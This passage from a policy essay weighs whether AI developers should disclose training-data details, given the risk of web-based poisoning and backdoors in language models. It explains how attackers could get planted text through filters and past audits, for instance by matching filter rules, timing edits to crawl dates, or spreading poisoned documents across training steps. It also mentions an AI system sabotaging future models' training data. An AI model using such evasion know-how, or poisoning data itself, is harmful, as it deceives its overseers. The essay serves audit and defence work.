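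Nobody could have done the same with a secret dataset. But the list had been public for about 21 months before Thiel's report, so openness didn't lead to quick discovery. Models already trained on the images didn't change when LAION withdrew the links. Poisoned text is harder to find than these images because no database of known examples exists. Zhang and colleagues found a crawler trap's page in FineWeb only because they already knew which web addresses to check.

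An open corpus lets many people try different detection methods. A program could look for rare phrases, such as "seven copper herons", that recur across unrelated websites and are always followed by the same kind of text. This might catch a crude backdoor, but a careful attacker could evade it by using an ordinary phrase or varying the wording.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, has a different objection to relying on lists of contents: knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why the developer included it, and nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers find and prioritise pages. Orr is mainly concerned with bias and people's rights, where the reasons for a choice matter a great deal, but for poisoning the result of the selection matters more than the reason. Two developers might list the same forum, with one training on every post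 and the other only on posts with many votes. A list of domains would make them look equally exposed, but pass rates would show the difference.

### The arguments for secrecy

Developers' first objection is commercial. Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that a company can gain an advantage from good datasets that its competitors lack or don't know about. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their Californian disclosures to comply with the law without weakening their trade-secret claims. xAI has made the trade-secret argument in court, but so far it hasn't identified a specific secret.

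The argument against publishing is fairly strong for token shares and exact filter settings, which developers spend money and computing power to work out, but much weaker for a pass rate. A competitor who learned that 5% of test pages got through would still not know which rules had stopped the rest. Belfield also answers the complaint that disclosure is a burden, arguing that companies already hold most of the information and that writing it up would cost very little compared with a frontier training run.

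Legal liability may be the stronger motive for secrecy, because a detailed source list could give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues point out that a company might rationally prefer to break a disclosure law, since California's penalties are at most $2,500 per violation and a copyright case could cost far more. This explains companies' silence but doesn't show that it benefits the public. Pass rates avoid the legal problem, because the developer can write the test pages itself.

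In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall compare AI companies with tobacco, drug and chemical companies, and warn that AI developers may have reasons to conceal or distort evidence of risk. Their policy options include limiting confidentiality protections and protecting whistleblowers. Either could help if a developer found planted text in its training data and told nobody.

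Privacy is a good reason not to release everything. A corpus may contain personal details from the web, and some developers train on users' conversations. An unrestricted search service could also expose people, for example by confirming that a document about someone's illness was in the data. These concerns don't apply to crawl dates or pass rates, and hardly apply to lists of large websites.

### How much secrecy hinders an attacker

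The last argument is that disclosure would help attackers. The main poisoning experiments show that an attacker doesn't need to know the data mixture once the poisoned text is in the corpus. They did not test whether knowing the mixture would help an attacker get the text into the corpus.

Banerjee describes poisoning through the web as "spray and pray", because attackers can't control whether their text survives filtering or gets selected for training. Secrecy therefore offers some protection at this stage. It protects least against someone who posts thousands of pages across many sites, because that attacker can accept that most will fail. Such an attacker can also get a reasonable idea of what usually passes from public filters.

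Exact filter rules would be more useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that a detail as small as the full stops at the ends of paragraphs can decide whether a page passes, and an attacker who knew such a rule could design pages to satisfy it. Knowing the filters helped much less with comments, which Graf and colleagues rewrote repeatedly without making a significant difference.

Disclosing source names and dates could help a targeted attacker. If a developer announced in advance when it would copy a wiki, an attacker could time an edit to be included. Announcing the date a month after the copy was made would not help anyone tamper with that copy, but if the developer followed a regular schedule, an attacker could predict the next one. Naming a small site could also lead an attacker to post there before the next crawl. Naming Wikipedia, GitHub or Reddit would reveal little, because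 attackers would already expect developers to use them.

A public search service could help attackers more than any source list. They could search for their own planted sentences, learn which sites and writing styles had worked, and improve their next campaign. Delaying access until after a model's release wouldn't fully prevent this, because developers reuse data and filters for later models. Restricting searches to approved users and recording every query would reduce the risk.

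Secrecy also fails if someone steals the information. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese spies breaking into an AI company, studying its filters, and then flooding public code repositories with text that passes them. Such an attacker would know more about the corpus than any independent assessor.

On balance, the security argument justifies withholding filter thresholds, future collection dates and unrestricted search access, but not past Common Crawl releases, the largest domains or overall pass rates. Disclosing those would help assessors a lot and most attackers only a little.

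### Who could receive what

A developer can disclose details about its training data to selected parties without making them public. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to give governments or other trusted bodies the details they couldn't safely publish. Belfield suggests that, before training begins, companies could describe their pretraining data and the steps they have taken against poisoning.

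An auditor bound by confidentiality could see the filter rules, search the corpus and run the pass-rate test with pages the developer hadn't seen. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes requiring developers above a certain threshold to disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to an outside evaluator. The public would still have to trust the auditor, whom the developer may have chosen and paid. A published audit should therefore state what the auditor could see, which tests the auditor ran and which requests the developer refused.

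Banerjee and Aarne suggest a tougher test, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models as part of exercises led by the US government. This test would include the crawling stage, which the pass-rate test leaves out. The testers would need to use harmless triggers and behaviours, and they might have to wait months for the next model.

The EU's AI Office can require technical documentation on how a developer obtained, selected and cleaned its data, beyond what the public summary contains, but someone still has to check that the documentation is true. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. A training corpus is harder to check, because an inspector can more easily confirm that a developer used the listed datasets than that it used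 no others.

Business customers have an advantage over other outsiders because they may know a likely trigger, such as a file path containing their own company's name. A bank could ask the developer to search the corpus for the bank's name near commands that download and run programs. The bank would need only the number of matches and a description of anything suspicious. The AI Act also entitles customers that build products on the model to some information about where the training data came from and how it was cleaned, but they would learn much less from this than from a search.

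### Proving which data a model was trained on

All of these arrangements depend on the developer showing people the corpus it actually trained the model on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way to check this. The developer gives a verifier its training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and the verifier looks for signs that this data produced the model.

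The method has three main parts. The first fixes the model's starting values and the order of the data. The developer must calculate both from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing even one character would produce a completely different order. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset later that fits the finished model.

The second part uses the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

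M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then slowly fall. If the jump is missing, the developer probably didn't use the text when it claimed to.

In the third part, the verifier repeats short stretches of training and checks that the results match the saved checkpoints. This takes much more computation than the other tests, so the verifier can do it for only a few stretches. The other tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training.

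The researchers tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When they secretly added code to one of the 18 stretches of training, equal to 5% of that stretch's data, the memory test didn't detect it, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Repeating that stretch of training did reveal the code. But the addition was about 25 million tokens, some 60 times as much as in the 250-document attack. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

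Later methods check more of the training. In *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor repeats individual training steps but updates only the model's last layers, which takes about a third as long as a full step. The paper reports reliable detection when at least 10% of a batch is poisoned, in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the model and its data at every training step, in a signed chain that nobody can alter unnoticed. Liu and Sharma then repeat a random selection of steps to check the records. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. The practical version assumes that a dishonest developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records.

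The protection from random repeats depends on how widely someone spreads the cheating. If an auditor repeats a share p of the steps and k of them are false, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − p)^k

If the auditor repeated 1% of training steps, an insider who hid one poisoned document in each of 250 steps would escape detection 8% of the time. Putting all 250 documents into a single step would raise that to 99%, unless another check caught the change.

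These methods are designed to catch a developer or employee who lies about the data. They don't catch text that an outsider plants on the web, because an honest developer includes it in the declared corpus without knowing, and the proof still succeeds. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) acknowledges this limitation of its own method, which uses zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove how many documents contain "seven copper herons" without showing the documents.

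*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that zero-knowledge proofs of a whole training run still take far too much computation for large language models. It offers a less demanding alternative, which proves how well a finished model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. Producing a proof took 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that the paper covered. Such a proof doesn't directly show what was in the training data, but it might make the marked-text test possible on a closed model. The owner of the imaginary ferry timetable could submit all 1,000 sentences and learn which one the model predicted best, without seeing its weights.

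With a verified corpus, the developer could also search for backdoors more directly. Banerjee suggests running the entire training dataset through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. The trigger must be in the planted text, so the developer wouldn't need to guess it. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model over text takes a third as much compute as training on it, so the check would add at least a third to the compute needed for pretraining. The developer would still need to know roughly what kind of behaviour to look for.

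### What developers say about their defences

Anthropic has written more frankly about the difficulty of catching data poisoning than about its defences against it. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". It also took part in the 250-document study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. That shows Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't show how much planted text its filters stop.

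The Opus 4.6 report lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" as a risk, but METR (2026), a research organisation that reviewed the report, explains that the listed risks are acts of sabotage by the AI system itself. Even from a strong answer on that risk, an assessor would learn little about whether strangers could poison the training data through the web. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring training data, but its only subsection is about testing the monitoring of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the section focuses on later training rather than web pages.

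A company's own report can also miss a whole source of risk, as Anthropic's did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later report in which Anthropic admitted that its February assessment had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said that similar unknown problems were now more likely. The missing bioweapon filters had nothing to do with poisoning, but contractors' work can be a source of training data.

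OpenAI's European summary for Astra gives no filtering methods or results. The data and training section of the GPT-5.6 system card is less than a page long, which leaves little room for measurements. Some relevant statements may not be public. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a form for documenting training data, but companies that sign the code don't have to publish the completed form.

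A company with a short data section may still have defences, and may have described them elsewhere. Before recording that Google, Meta, xAI or any other developer says nothing about poisoning, an assessor should search its system cards, safety framework and risk reports, and list the documents searched. It is also worth asking the company directly.

### Questions to put to a developer

A developer can reasonably decline to answer some of these questions in public. It is acceptable for the developer to reply that it gave the information to an auditor, if it names the auditor and says what the auditor was allowed to see.

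| Question | A sufficient answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which Common Crawl releases did you use, and when did your own crawling for pretraining end? | Release names and a final date for each stage of training | "Publicly available data from varying periods" |
| How much of the filtered corpus comes from sites where strangers can post? | Token shares for the largest domains, and a total for smaller sites | A list of kinds of website |
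| What share of planted test pages passes your filters, and how often do you repeat those that pass? | Separate rates for pages, comments and code, with the number tested and the date | "Our advanced filters remove low-quality content" |
| Will you search the corpus for phrases we supply? | Counts for each stage of training, including synthetic text made from matching pages | "The model doesn't store its training data" |
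| Can you detect backdoors planted through pretraining? | Detection and false-alarm rates on test models that the company poisoned, measured after post-training | Good scores on ordinary safety tests |
| Have you found planted text, and what would you do if you did? | What the company searched for, what it found, and when it would retrain a model or warn customers | "We are not aware of any incidents", with no account of a search |
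| Who has checked these answers? | The auditor's name, access and tests, and any requests the company refused | "We work with trusted experts" |
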